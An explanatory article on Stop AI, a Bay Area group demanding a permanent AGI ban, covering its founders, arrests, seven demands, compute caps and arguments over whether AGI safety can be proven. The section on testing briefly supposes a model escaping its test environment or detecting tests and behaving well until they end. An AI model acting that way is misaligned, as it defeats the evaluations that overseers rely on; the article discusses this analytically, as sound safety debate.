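# Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence

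## What is Stop AI and where did it come from?

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024. Its members have since picketed AI companies and chained shut the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one has gone to jail for it. Stop AI describes itself as "a non-violent civil resistance organization" in the proposal that sets out its demands.

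Many people fear advanced AI, but Stop AI stands out among them because it demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and its members break the law to press for it. The way the group began gives some reason to doubt that the demand for a permanent ban led to the lawbreaking.

### The fear behind the group

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI at least as capable as a human across nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program can beat any person at chess but do nothing else, whereas an AGI could do law, chemistry and programming at least as well as an able person. Definitions vary in how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition Stop AI (2025) quoted in a press release. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all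 intellectual tasks.

People who worry about AGI usually worry that it might soon lead to superintelligence. AI research is an intellectual task, so an AI that did it better than the best human researchers could design a more capable successor, which could design another, and so on. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Stop AI's members regard its start as the point of no return. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says on its website that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

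Such a system could kill everyone without malice, the argument goes, if it is very capable, pursues the goal it was given by whatever means work best, and people turn out to be in the way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with an AGI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which it does even if that means eliminating humanity. Morgan (2026), who retold the example in an UnHerd article on Stop AI, also described a different worry, that people will deliberately use powerful AI to cause wars or disease. Reichstadter told her that AI systems could become powerful enough to control the world "even without consciousness". Stop AI argues in its own writings that a more intelligent AI might drive humans extinct, as humans have done to many less intelligent species.

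Some people who build these systems have given similar warnings. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed an open letter asking companies to pause AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google that May to speak about the dangers. Weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic wrote in its paperwork for going public in October 2026 that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

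Nobody has settled how likely extinction is. To recruit for a protest at OpenAI, Stop AI cited a 19% chance from a poll of 2,700 AI researchers, 50% from Hinton and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Estimates that far apart cannot all rest on good evidence, but even a 19% chance would be alarming for a product under development.

### From "No AGI" to Stop AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter that inspired the name of the protest group PauseAI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded the group in Utrecht that May, and it spread through local chapters. A separate American organisation, PauseAI US, formed under Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked on wild animal welfare.

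Kirchner was meanwhile running social media accounts and organising protests under the name "No AGI". It is unclear how much of an organisation this was. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* called it a political group founded by Kirchner, while Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* called it an informal hashtag.

On Monday 12 February 2024, No AGI and PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Dozens of people came in the evening, as employees were leaving work. The month before, OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and within days news came out that it had taken on the Pentagon as a client. The protesters called on OpenAI to stop working with the Pentagon and on its engineers to stop working on AGI.

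The two organisers already disagreed about their long-term demands. Elmore told VentureBeat that she wanted a global pause on frontier development of AGI "until it's safe". Kirchner said that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place", and suggested research on whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) as a way to keep human thought ahead. Besides extinction, he spoke of a "psychological threat". If AGI did everything for everyone, he said, people would lose their work and with it much of the meaning in their lives. This reason for never building AGI would still apply even if AGI were proved safe.

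They protested together despite disagreeing about the goal. By nearly every account, they stopped cooperating because they disagreed about whether to break the law. In a November 2025 statement, PauseAI US said Stop AI existed because PauseAI's leaders would not let Kirchner and Reichstadter carry out illegal actions, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." The PauseAI US statement added that the group had been the main organiser of the February protest and had kept it within the law.

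PauseAI had good reason to stress its distance when it made that statement, because police were looking for Kirchner at the time. But Morgan, who spent time with Reichstadter, gives the same cause for the split. She says Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting Kirchner through PauseAI, and the two bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI forbade. She doesn't mention an expulsion.

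In April 2022 Reichstadter went on hunger strike for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County over climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video from the bridge. So he believed in these methods before he took up AI, and had used them for causes with quite different demands. While still co-organising a lawful protest, Kirchner had said AGI should never exist. This suggests that the demand and the tactics had separate origins, but the goal can't be credited simply to one man and the method to the other, since PauseAI says both men wanted to break the law by the time they left.

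### The people

Kirchner, who was 27 when he disappeared in November 2025, was the group's best-known voice on the danger of extinction until Stop AI expelled him that month for assaulting another member. Nearly every report also names Reichstadter, 45, a father of two, as a founder. Derek Allen is less visible. Stop AI named only Kirchner and Reichstadter as co-founders in a press release on 16 April 2025, but it called Allen a co-founder in another on 24 July (Stop AI, 2025).

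Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a protest in support of Palestine and started going to meetings. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she became one of the lead organisers and, at 69, the first person known to have gone to jail for protesting against AI. Her reasons differ from Kirchner's. She told Morgan that the trouble with AI comes from "corporations running the world", and that for her the campaign is about being anti-establishment and anti-fascist.

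Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, became leader after an election in the autumn of 2025 and began to broaden the group's message beyond extinction, because he thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". He was the member Kirchner assaulted. Remmelt Ellen advises the group from outside its leadership, and after Kirchner vanished he publicly asked activists to stop claiming that AGI may kill everyone by 2027.

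Reichstadter's formal position is harder to establish, though he seems to work alongside the group now. Morgan wrote in February 2026 that he had left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. In April 2026, Stop AI posted that it had removed him and Kirchner in 2025. Later in 2026, however, he stood beside Kaufmyn at a Stop AI press conference, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) called him "currently affiliated" with the group. If Morgan's date is right, Reichstadter had already left when he began his best-known action, a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, on 1 September 2025, although Transformer's guide counted it as a Stop AI action.

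### How big it is and who runs it

Stop AI's plan calls for 3.5% of the population to join in peaceful protest, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. The group is tiny by that standard. Sign-ups for its protests on Luma, an events website, are in the tens: 42 for a protest at OpenAI hosted by Hall, 13 for Stop AI's *Next Protest at OpenAI*, and 23 for a third protest hosted by Stop AI. These counts may well overstate attendance, since signing up on a website is easy.

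Even fewer will risk arrest. Before a Saturday protest at OpenAI in early 2025, the group announced that at least six people would sit down in front of the doors, and police arrested three, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. In 2026, about 20 members came to a press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before Kaufmyn was due in court. Gazetteer SF's reporter was the only journalist who came in response to the press release, and described the group's online presence as "meager". Kaufmyn said that the court had given her only a few days' notice and that many more people were probably watching the livestream.

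The larger protests of 2026 were part of a wider movement. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, counted hundreds of people marching in July from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some under a giant PauseAI banner. Stop AI had joined an earlier "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco in March.

The leadership has become more collective since the founders' time. Hall won election as sole leader, but by February 2026 Morgan was describing a leadership council that included Kaufmyn. In April, Valerie Sizemore, who also handles the press, spoke to Goldman as one of five co-leaders. Members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for mass civil disobedience, have been mentoring them. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the aim was to strengthen the group's internal culture after Kirchner's disappearance and to broaden its message to cover surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses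 as well as extinction. Stop AI, whose founder had started by rejecting AGI outright, was by then recruiting people over several grievances.

Stop AI has continued to block doors. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. A police lieutenant said all four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. Members of Stop AI kept protesting around the building afterwards. The crowd at the demonstration included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and David Krueger, an AI professor. Sizemore has described Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, as loosely affiliated with Stop AI. Many of the demonstrators were calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is a narrower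 demand than Stop AI's.

Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. Reichstadter had held one at Anthropic a year earlier. Callender was on his tenth day when Pho (2026) wrote about him on 2 December in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, which is about the AI safety movement as a whole and its reluctance to take drastic measures.

### Chronology

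- **12 February 2024:** Kirchner's No AGI and PauseAI US protest together outside OpenAI.
- **2024:** Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI.
- **22 February 2025:** Members block the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police arrest three.
- **August 2025:** Reichstadter leaves the group, by Morgan's account.
- **1 September 2025:** Reichstadter begins a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic.
- **Autumn 2025:** Hall wins election as leader.
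- **Early November 2025:** A member of the activists' defence team serves a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on stage.
- **21 November 2025:** Members find Kirchner gone from his home, days after expelling him, and OpenAI tells staff to stay indoors.
- **December 2025:** Police book Reichstadter into jail on an allegation that he broke a court order to keep away from OpenAI.
- **March 2026:** Stop AI takes part in a "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco.
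- **April 2026:** Stop AI condemns an attempted firebombing of Altman's home and says the suspect was never a member.
- **14 August 2026:** Kaufmyn begins a jail term for the February 2025 blockade.
- **19 November 2026:** Police arrest Reichstadter and three others at Anthropic's headquarters.

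## What exactly does Stop AI want banned?

Stop AI calls for a permanent ban on AGI, but its "Stop AI Proposal", written in August 2024 and edited in February 2025, would ban much more. The proposal would eliminate every AI model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One measure, read literally, would end nearly every use of neural networks, the kind of software behind almost all modern AI.

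In that document, AGI means an AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. GPT-4 fell well short of this, but Stop AI sets its limit at GPT-4 because of what it thinks such a model could become.

### The seven demands

Stop AI's first demand is that governments make AI companies shut down all work on "general-purpose" models and destroy the existing ones, and that governments permanently ban their development. A model counts as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4, which could learn to do tasks in many fields without anyone programming it for them. Stop AI argues that such a model could in principle automate AI research and set off recursive self-improvement, so a ban that began only at AGI might come too late. Setting the threshold this low means the ban would cover practically every chatbot on the market.

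The next two demands are about enforcement. Stop AI wants governments to disband any company that exists only to make general-purpose models, and any division of a larger company that does so. OpenAI and Anthropic would disappear, while Google would lose Google DeepMind and keep its search engine. Stop AI also wants governments to track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and to cut off companies that try to build general-purpose AI. Tracking hardware is probably the most practical item on the list, because the biggest models need huge numbers of chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, began its search for the largest ones with developers known to have enough hardware to train them.

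Fourth, Stop AI wants a new US federal agency whose only job is to protect Americans from the harms of AI. Its unusual rules about who may work there would mainly affect how long the ban lasts.

The fifth demand is a list of bans on harms that AI already does:

- A profession could vote by simple majority to keep an AI tool out of a given kind of work, to save its members' jobs. Stop AI would like every profession to unionise so that it can hold such votes.
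- Nobody could make or use AI-generated text, images, audio or video, and governments would destroy all that exists.
- Nobody could use AI for mass surveillance or censorship.
- Developers could not release large models as open source, for anyone to download and run.
- Nobody could use AI in fields where biased training data makes it do more harm than good. The proposal's example is an insurer whose AI wrongly turns down claims because of the claimant's race, age, sex or health.

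The ban on generated content is the most sweeping of these because it has no size limit. It would cover a machine translation of a menu as well as a fake video of a president. Stop AI's reasons for it are scams, fake pornography, forged political messages and the use of artists' work without permission. These are real harms, but the group also warns that people already can't tell what is real, and tells readers they can't know whether the proposal itself is AI-generated. That would make the ban hard to carry out, because a government that can't identify AI-generated text can't destroy all of it and would destroy some human writing by mistake.

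The sixth demand is that AI never infringe the rights to vote, assemble and speak freely. The last is that governments listen to the public. Stop AI cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute in which 82% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, 72% wanted development to slow down, and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI added that 76% thought policy should keep AI from "quickly reaching superhuman capabilities".

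The polls suggest that a ban on superintelligence would be popular, but they don't show that most people want AI development to stop, as Stop AI concludes. Wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting it to stop, and someone who doesn't want superintelligence may be quite content with GPT-4. The polls also offer no support for destroying models that people already use.

### The two compute caps

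Nobody can test whether a model is as capable as GPT-4 until it exists. A limit on computation avoids this problem because a developer can work out the computation before training starts. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) measures training mainly by the total number of these operations. According to Epoch AI, the total is also a useful stand-in for capability, since models trained with more computation tend to score higher on tests.

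Stop AI's first cap is 10^25 FLOP. The group wants governments to immediately destroy any neural network trained with more than that and ban anyone from making another. It chose the figure because training GPT-4 took about that much, though Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to identify models that pose "systemic risks" and place extra requirements on their developers.

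Epoch AI identified 33 models over the cap, and another 22 that it thought were probably under it but could not rule out. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the true number must be higher by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the cap by the end of 2028. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size produced Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the cap.

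Stop AI admits that this cap will go out of date. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so they could train a model as good as GPT-4 without exceeding the limit. Something like this seems to have happened already. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which the cap would allow, but when Epoch AI estimated the figure from the model's test scores, it got 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the cap. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so one case proves little, but it fits what Stop AI expected. Stop AI suggests lowering the cap over time or limiting something else, such as the number of weights (the adjustable numbers that a network learns).

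As a precaution, it also proposes a second cap of 10^12 FLOP, ten trillion times lower than the first, but makes a mistake in describing it. Stop AI calls this limit 1 teraFLOP and says it is similar in power to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 "with 80 teraFLOPs".

Watson's 80 teraFLOPS is a speed: 80 trillion operations every second. The cap is a total for the whole of training. Comparing the two is like comparing the length of a road with the speed of a car. At Watson's speed, a machine would get through the entire allowance in

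10^12 ÷ (80 × 10^12 per second) = 1/80 of a second, or 12.5 milliseconds.

Even if both figures were speeds, one would be 80 times the other, which is not very similar.

A standard rule of thumb shows how little training 10^12 operations allow. For each example, a network first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (another word for a weight): one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. So the total is roughly

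6 × parameters × examples.

A network with 100,000 parameters uses 600,000 operations per example, so it could train on about 1.7 million examples before it hit the cap. This is enough to learn to recognize handwritten digits. The usual training set for that task has 60,000 images, so the network could go through it about 28 times. A small language model might have a billion parameters, and each example is a token, meaning a word or part of a word. It could train on 167 tokens, about one paragraph, before it had to stop learning permanently.

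The table compares the second cap with four AI systems. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, convinced most researchers that such networks were the best way to recognise pictures. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. The figures for these two are rough, and those for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^12 cap | Time needed at Watson's speed |
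|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network the second cap allows | 10^12 | 1 | 12.5 milliseconds |
| AlexNet | about 5 × 10^17 | 500,000 | under 2 hours |
| AlphaFold 2 | about 3 × 10^21 | 3 billion | about 14 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 trillion | about 8,300 years |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 trillion | about 200,000 years |

Stop AI says the second cap should allow some "domain-specific" tools, meaning AI that does one kind of job, while keeping a safe distance from general-purpose AI. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 are both clearly domain-specific, but both are far over the limit. Perhaps the group was thinking of what a computer like Watson could do in a reasonable time. In a year, such a computer could perform about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, which is about 2.5 billion times the group's actual cap. A cap at that level would allow AlexNet, come close to allowing AlphaFold 2 and rule out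 GPT-4, which exceeds it by a factor of more than 8,000. That is roughly what the group says it wants.

Because of this slip, no register of hardware could enforce the second cap. Tracking chips works because giant models need giant data centres, but an ordinary laptop can perform 10^12 operations in seconds. A regulator would also need rules on which operations to count, and Stop AI's proposal has none. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on limiting AI, give a detailed counting method, on the grounds that meaningful controls on compute depend on one.

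The group realises the second cap would be disruptive. It first says governments should phase out networks above the limit slowly, to prevent "infrastructure collapse", but then says a swift ban would be better than a slow one because collapse is better than extinction. That is true, but it only matters if networks between the two caps could cause extinction. The only reason the proposal gives for fearing them is that training may become more efficient. Training would have to become about 20 trillion times more efficient for a network trained with 10^12 operations to match GPT-4.

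### Does it want to ban all AI?

Stop AI says in its proposal that it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." Transformer corrected its guide to the protest groups in November 2025 to clarify that not all of them oppose every form of AI.

"Not necessarily" is accurate, though how much AI would survive depends heavily on which cap applies. The first cap would leave a lot. Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none, so a biologist could keep using AlphaFold 2. It found no image generators above that threshold either, so only the separate ban on generated content would cover them. The second cap would leave only tiny networks like the digit reader and programs that don't use neural networks, such as route planners and old-fashioned chess programs. Even these would be open to a vote by the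 profession concerned.

Stop AI also wants to let illustrators vote an AI tool out of their trade, and to ban biased insurance software and AI-generated pictures. These may be good ideas, but humanity would survive without them. Other demands would be redundant if the first were met. Stop AI wants professions to vote on whether to use general-purpose tools, and developers to stop releasing large models as open source, but its first demand would already eliminate those tools and models. The group probably collected demands from people with different complaints about AI and did not reconcile them. Someone could support half of them without thinking that AGI would kill anyone or that a ban must be permanent.

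### What makes the ban permanent

Stop AI deliberately gives no condition under which governments could lift the ban, because it holds that no experiment could show that AGI would stay safe forever. The only change it foresees is lowering the compute cap as training methods improve. Two of its demands, destroying the models and breaking up the companies, would also make the ban hard to undo, because anyone who wanted to start again would have to rebuild both.

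The strongest safeguard is the rule about who may work for the new federal agency. Members must not benefit from AI's development. Stop AI says developers currently release new systems faster than officials can understand them, so members must also understand AI at an expert level without the companies' help. Most importantly, in the group's view, they must believe that the control problem is impossible to solve. The control problem is how to make an AI that is more capable than people reliably act as people intend. Stop AI writes that members who thought it solvable would fail to do what a permanent ban requires.

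The first two rules are sensible for any regulator. The third would require the officials best placed to notice a way to control AGI to deny that one could exist, and an expert who changed her mind would no longer qualify for the job. Some beliefs are fair job requirements, as Stop AI could reply. A patent office can reasonably want examiners who reject perpetual motion, because physicists agree that it is impossible. But AI researchers do not agree that controlling AGI is impossible, so the rule would settle an open scientific question by hiring only people on one side of it.

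Even so, the rule could not make the ban legally permanent. Congress would have to create the agency, and a later Congress could abolish it or change its rules. "Permanent" in Stop AI's demand can only mean that the ban would have no expiry date and no provision for ending it, unlike a ban that lapses once scientists agree the technology is safe.

### From AGI to superintelligence

For its first year or so, the group's public demand was about AGI. An organiser used that term in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (October 2024), a post announcing a sit-in. KTVU reported that the group's demand at the February 2025 blockade was for OpenAI to close and the government to ban AGI permanently. The press release of 24 July 2025 repeated this demand and added that all projects working towards AGI must shut down. Five days later, a Change.org petition called *Stop the development of artificial general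 intelligence (AGI)* demanded a "complete and permanent ban", though its text does not mention Stop AI. The petition's main argument is that workers have political power because society needs their labour, and would lose it if AI did all the work. Like Kirchner's worry about meaning, this would be a reason to ban AGI even if it were perfectly safe.

Stop AI kept using the term AGI but changed its definition. The July press release used OpenAI's definition, which is about economically valuable work. An undated page advertising a protest defined AGI as an AI smarter than all human experts across all technical domains. This is a much more demanding definition, close to what others call superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, for instance, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans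 at most cognitive tasks.

The wording of Stop AI's demand changed in November 2025. In the public statement announcing Kirchner's expulsion, the group said it was working for "a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence" and did not mention AGI. A year earlier, according to WIRED, Kirchner had said in a press release that the general public would not find it radical to stop "AGI development altogether".

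These demands would ban different systems. A ban on superintelligence alone would allow every chatbot and image generator now on sale, and even an AI that could do any office job as well as a skilled person. A ban on AGI would forbid that AI but allow less capable models. The proposal's ban on general-purpose models would forbid nearly all of these systems. The difference between the first two bans now matters in practice. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he is right, Astra would be taken off the market under a ban on AGI but not under a ban on superintelligence. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for the narrower ban, which would prohibit superintelligence permanently.

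Stop AI probably still wanted AGI banned in November, despite the wording of its statement. It wrote the statement in an emergency, to warn people about a missing man, and had little reason to weigh its terms. By the group's own argument, a ban on superintelligence alone would be risky, since AGI could quickly turn into superintelligence. A narrower demand would also have fit poorly with the group's message, which it was then widening to harms that a ban on superintelligence would do little about. In February 2026 Morgan described the group's goal as a binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence.

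Morgan also asked Kaufmyn what she thought the goal was, and Kaufmyn said she wanted people from every walk of life to stand up to the billionaires and demand that they not build harmful technologies "when we are telling them not to". She did not mention AGI, superintelligence or a permanent ban, though she was among the members most willing to break the law for Stop AI and went to jail for the campaign six months later. She objected to companies building dangerous things against the public's wishes, and a person could hold that view and still accept AGI if the public one day agreed to it.

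## Could any evidence show that AGI is safe enough to build?

Some people in the AI industry hope that AGI will cure cancer and fix climate change. Stop AI answers that it makes no sense to build AGI for those benefits without proof that it "will stay safe forever". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody should build AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever.
2. No experiment can show that AGI will stay safe forever.
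3. So nobody should ever build it.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because premise 1 asks for proof while premise 2 rules out only experiments, and a mathematical proof is not an experiment. Stop AI closed this gap in a press release for its October 2024 sit-in, saying that there was no mathematical way to prove safety either. But it also concluded that AGI had more than a 99% chance of causing human extinction, which is a far bigger leap. Being unable to prove that a tossed coin will land heads doesn't make tails 99% likely. Remmelt Ellen, the group's adviser, admitted that his colleagues had made a leap and gave separate arguments for the figure.

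### What tests can show about "forever"

A safe year is some evidence that the next year will be safe too. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much in the eighteenth century. Suppose AGI has the same chance θ of getting through each year safely. Nobody knows θ, and before any tests every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). The chance of n safe years in a row is then the average of θ^n over all those values, which is 1/(n+1). The chance of n+m safe years in a row is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years will be safe if the first n were:

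(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 10 safe years, the chance that the next 100 will be safe is 11/111, or about 10%. For the next million years it is about 0.001%, and it approaches zero as the period gets longer. To be 99% sure of a safe century, people would first have to test AGI safely for 9,899 years.

This does not prove premise 2, because the uniform prior guarantees the result before any testing. "Always safe" means that θ is exactly 1, and a uniform prior gives any single value a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever come to believe a law of nature, since a law is a claim about all times and places.

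Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician, and Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, tackled this problem around 1920. They proposed giving a law some probability p before any tests and spreading only the remainder over the other possibilities. If AGI is always safe, n safe years are certain. Otherwise their chance is 1/(n+1), as before. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI is always safe, after n safe years, is

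p / (p + (1 − p)/(n + 1))

If p is 0.1 and n is 99, this comes to 0.1/0.109, or about 92%. The table shows how much depends on p.

| Probability of "always safe" before testing | After 9 safe years | After 99 | After 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row describes anyone who is certain that AGI can't be safe, and Stop AI would require roughly that certainty of staff at its proposed federal agency. For everyone else, tests can make "always safe" very probable but never certain. So premise 2 is true if "show" means "make certain", but the same is then true of every general claim in science.

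A worse problem with the calculation, and one that supports Stop AI's case, is that both formulas assume tests resemble later use. They count a safe year in a laboratory as much as a safe year in charge of a power grid. Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken that a farmer feeds every day until he wrings its neck. Either formula would have given the highest estimate of the chicken's safety on the morning it was killed, because its record of safe days was longest then.

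The assumption is reasonable for bridges, because next year's bridge is much the same as this year's. But AI systems change as developers make them more capable. A model that can't break out of its test environment is safe in the test whatever its goals are, so its result is little evidence about a successor that can break out. If there is an even chance that the next model is too different for the old tests to apply, the 92% drops to 51%, halfway back to the initial 10%. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

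Besides waiting for years to pass safely, developers can test a model in harsher conditions than it will face in use, for instance by giving it chances to escape, and they can examine its internal workings. These methods make the tests more relevant, but they still depend on someone thinking of the right conditions to test.

### Could a mathematical proof do better?

Programmers can sometimes prove that software will behave correctly for every possible input, which no number of tests could show. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. Neural networks are harder to verify, because nobody writes their weights by hand or can easily read them. But in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of networks of 300 neurons each, designed to help aircraft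 avoid collisions.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't work out, limits such methods. A perfect checker would correctly determine, for any program, whether running it would harm people. For any harmless program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell, for every harmless P, whether it finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so a perfect checker can't exist.

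This result is about all possible programs, so it doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is safe. Turing's theorem has the same limit, since anyone can see that a program that just prints "hello" will finish. A developer would only have to prove that one AGI is safe, and could design it to make the proof easier.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could presumably run any program it was given, so a question about this one machine becomes a question about all programs. That is a good reply if the machine has no restrictions, but a developer could add a checker that blocks any program it can't prove harmless. Turing's theorem allows such a checker, which would block some harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. A checker that blocked everything would also fit this description, so it remains open whether a cautious one could approve a useful AGI.

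Another difficulty is deciding what to prove. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in 2024 that an AI should come with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions will avoid them. The proof would be only as reliable as the model. The original proof of seL4, for example, assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so it did not rule out attacks that exploited a flaw in the chip. For AGI, the model would have to cover everything the AI might affect, including people, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to a person.

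A proof might be more practical for something smaller, such as the software that keeps an AI off the internet. Such a proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the AI's advice was safe to follow.

### Ellen and Landry's case that AGI is uncontrollable

Ellen doubts that anyone could make a sound model of AGI's effects on the world. He and Forrest Landry, a philosopher, also go further and argue that AGI would cause extinction if it lasted long enough, whatever its goals. Ellen's version runs roughly like this:

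1. AGI would consist of hardware and code, and making and maintaining these takes conditions that can kill people, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
2. The parts would vary, because factories make imperfect copies and code changes as it learns.
3. Parts whose effects helped them to last and to be copied would become more common, as in natural selection.
4. Over time, AGI would therefore change its surroundings to suit its parts, and people could not survive there.
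5. No control system could prevent this, because it would have to predict and correct too many of the parts' effects on the world.

If this is right, an AGI that passed every test and sincerely wanted to help people would still end up killing them.

The first three steps are plausible for machines that maintain and reproduce themselves without people, but much less so for an AGI in a data centre that people run and can switch off. The fifth step is the most doubtful, because natural selection depends on errors that survive copying, and engineers can make errors in copying digital code extremely rare. Ellen could reply that control has to work forever without a single failure. Animals' bodies are good at suppressing cells that multiply at the body's expense, yet many animals eventually get cancer.

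Whether AGI would almost certainly cause extinction eventually depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the total would pass 99% after about 4,600 years, and any constant risk would eventually add up to near certainty. But if the risk were 1% in the first year and then halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. Ellen himself says that failures would build up at an unknown rate, and in 2024 he was still inviting people to help formalise the argument.

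He also asks for less than the proposal does, which is proof of safety forever. He thinks people shouldn't develop AGI unless a sound model can at least guarantee that the long-term risk is below some reasonably tiny threshold, though he doesn't think anyone can meet this standard.

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, wants something closer to certainty. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he draws on Roman Yampolskiy's work to argue that any solution to the control problem will be "only probabilistic, not airtight", and that a superintelligence would exploit the smallest hole. When he put this to Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, Leike said that nothing in the real world is perfect and that there is only "good enough" and "not good enough". Even Yampolskiy was less strict than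 Hunt. He thought safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which could be better than nothing.

### Does building AGI require certainty?

Premise 1 would forbid nearly every technology if it applied to them all, because no experiment can show that a vaccine or a bridge will stay safe forever. Stop AI doesn't hold all AI to this standard. Its proposal would allow some tools that do one kind of job, though no experiment has shown that they will stay safe forever. The group accepts them because it thinks they are too weak to be very dangerous, which is an ordinary judgement about risk.

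Engineers study bridge collapses to build better bridges, and aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes. Stop AI can fairly reply that extinction is different, because if AGI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. This is the best argument for premise 1, and it justifies a much stricter standard for AGI than for bridges.

Physicists faced a similar decision in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and correctly concluded that it would lose energy too fast. But in 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium in it would contribute little. Calculations can be good evidence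 about an experiment that is too dangerous to run, but they can also leave something out. The physicists of 1942 also understood nuclear reactions far better than anyone now understands large neural networks.

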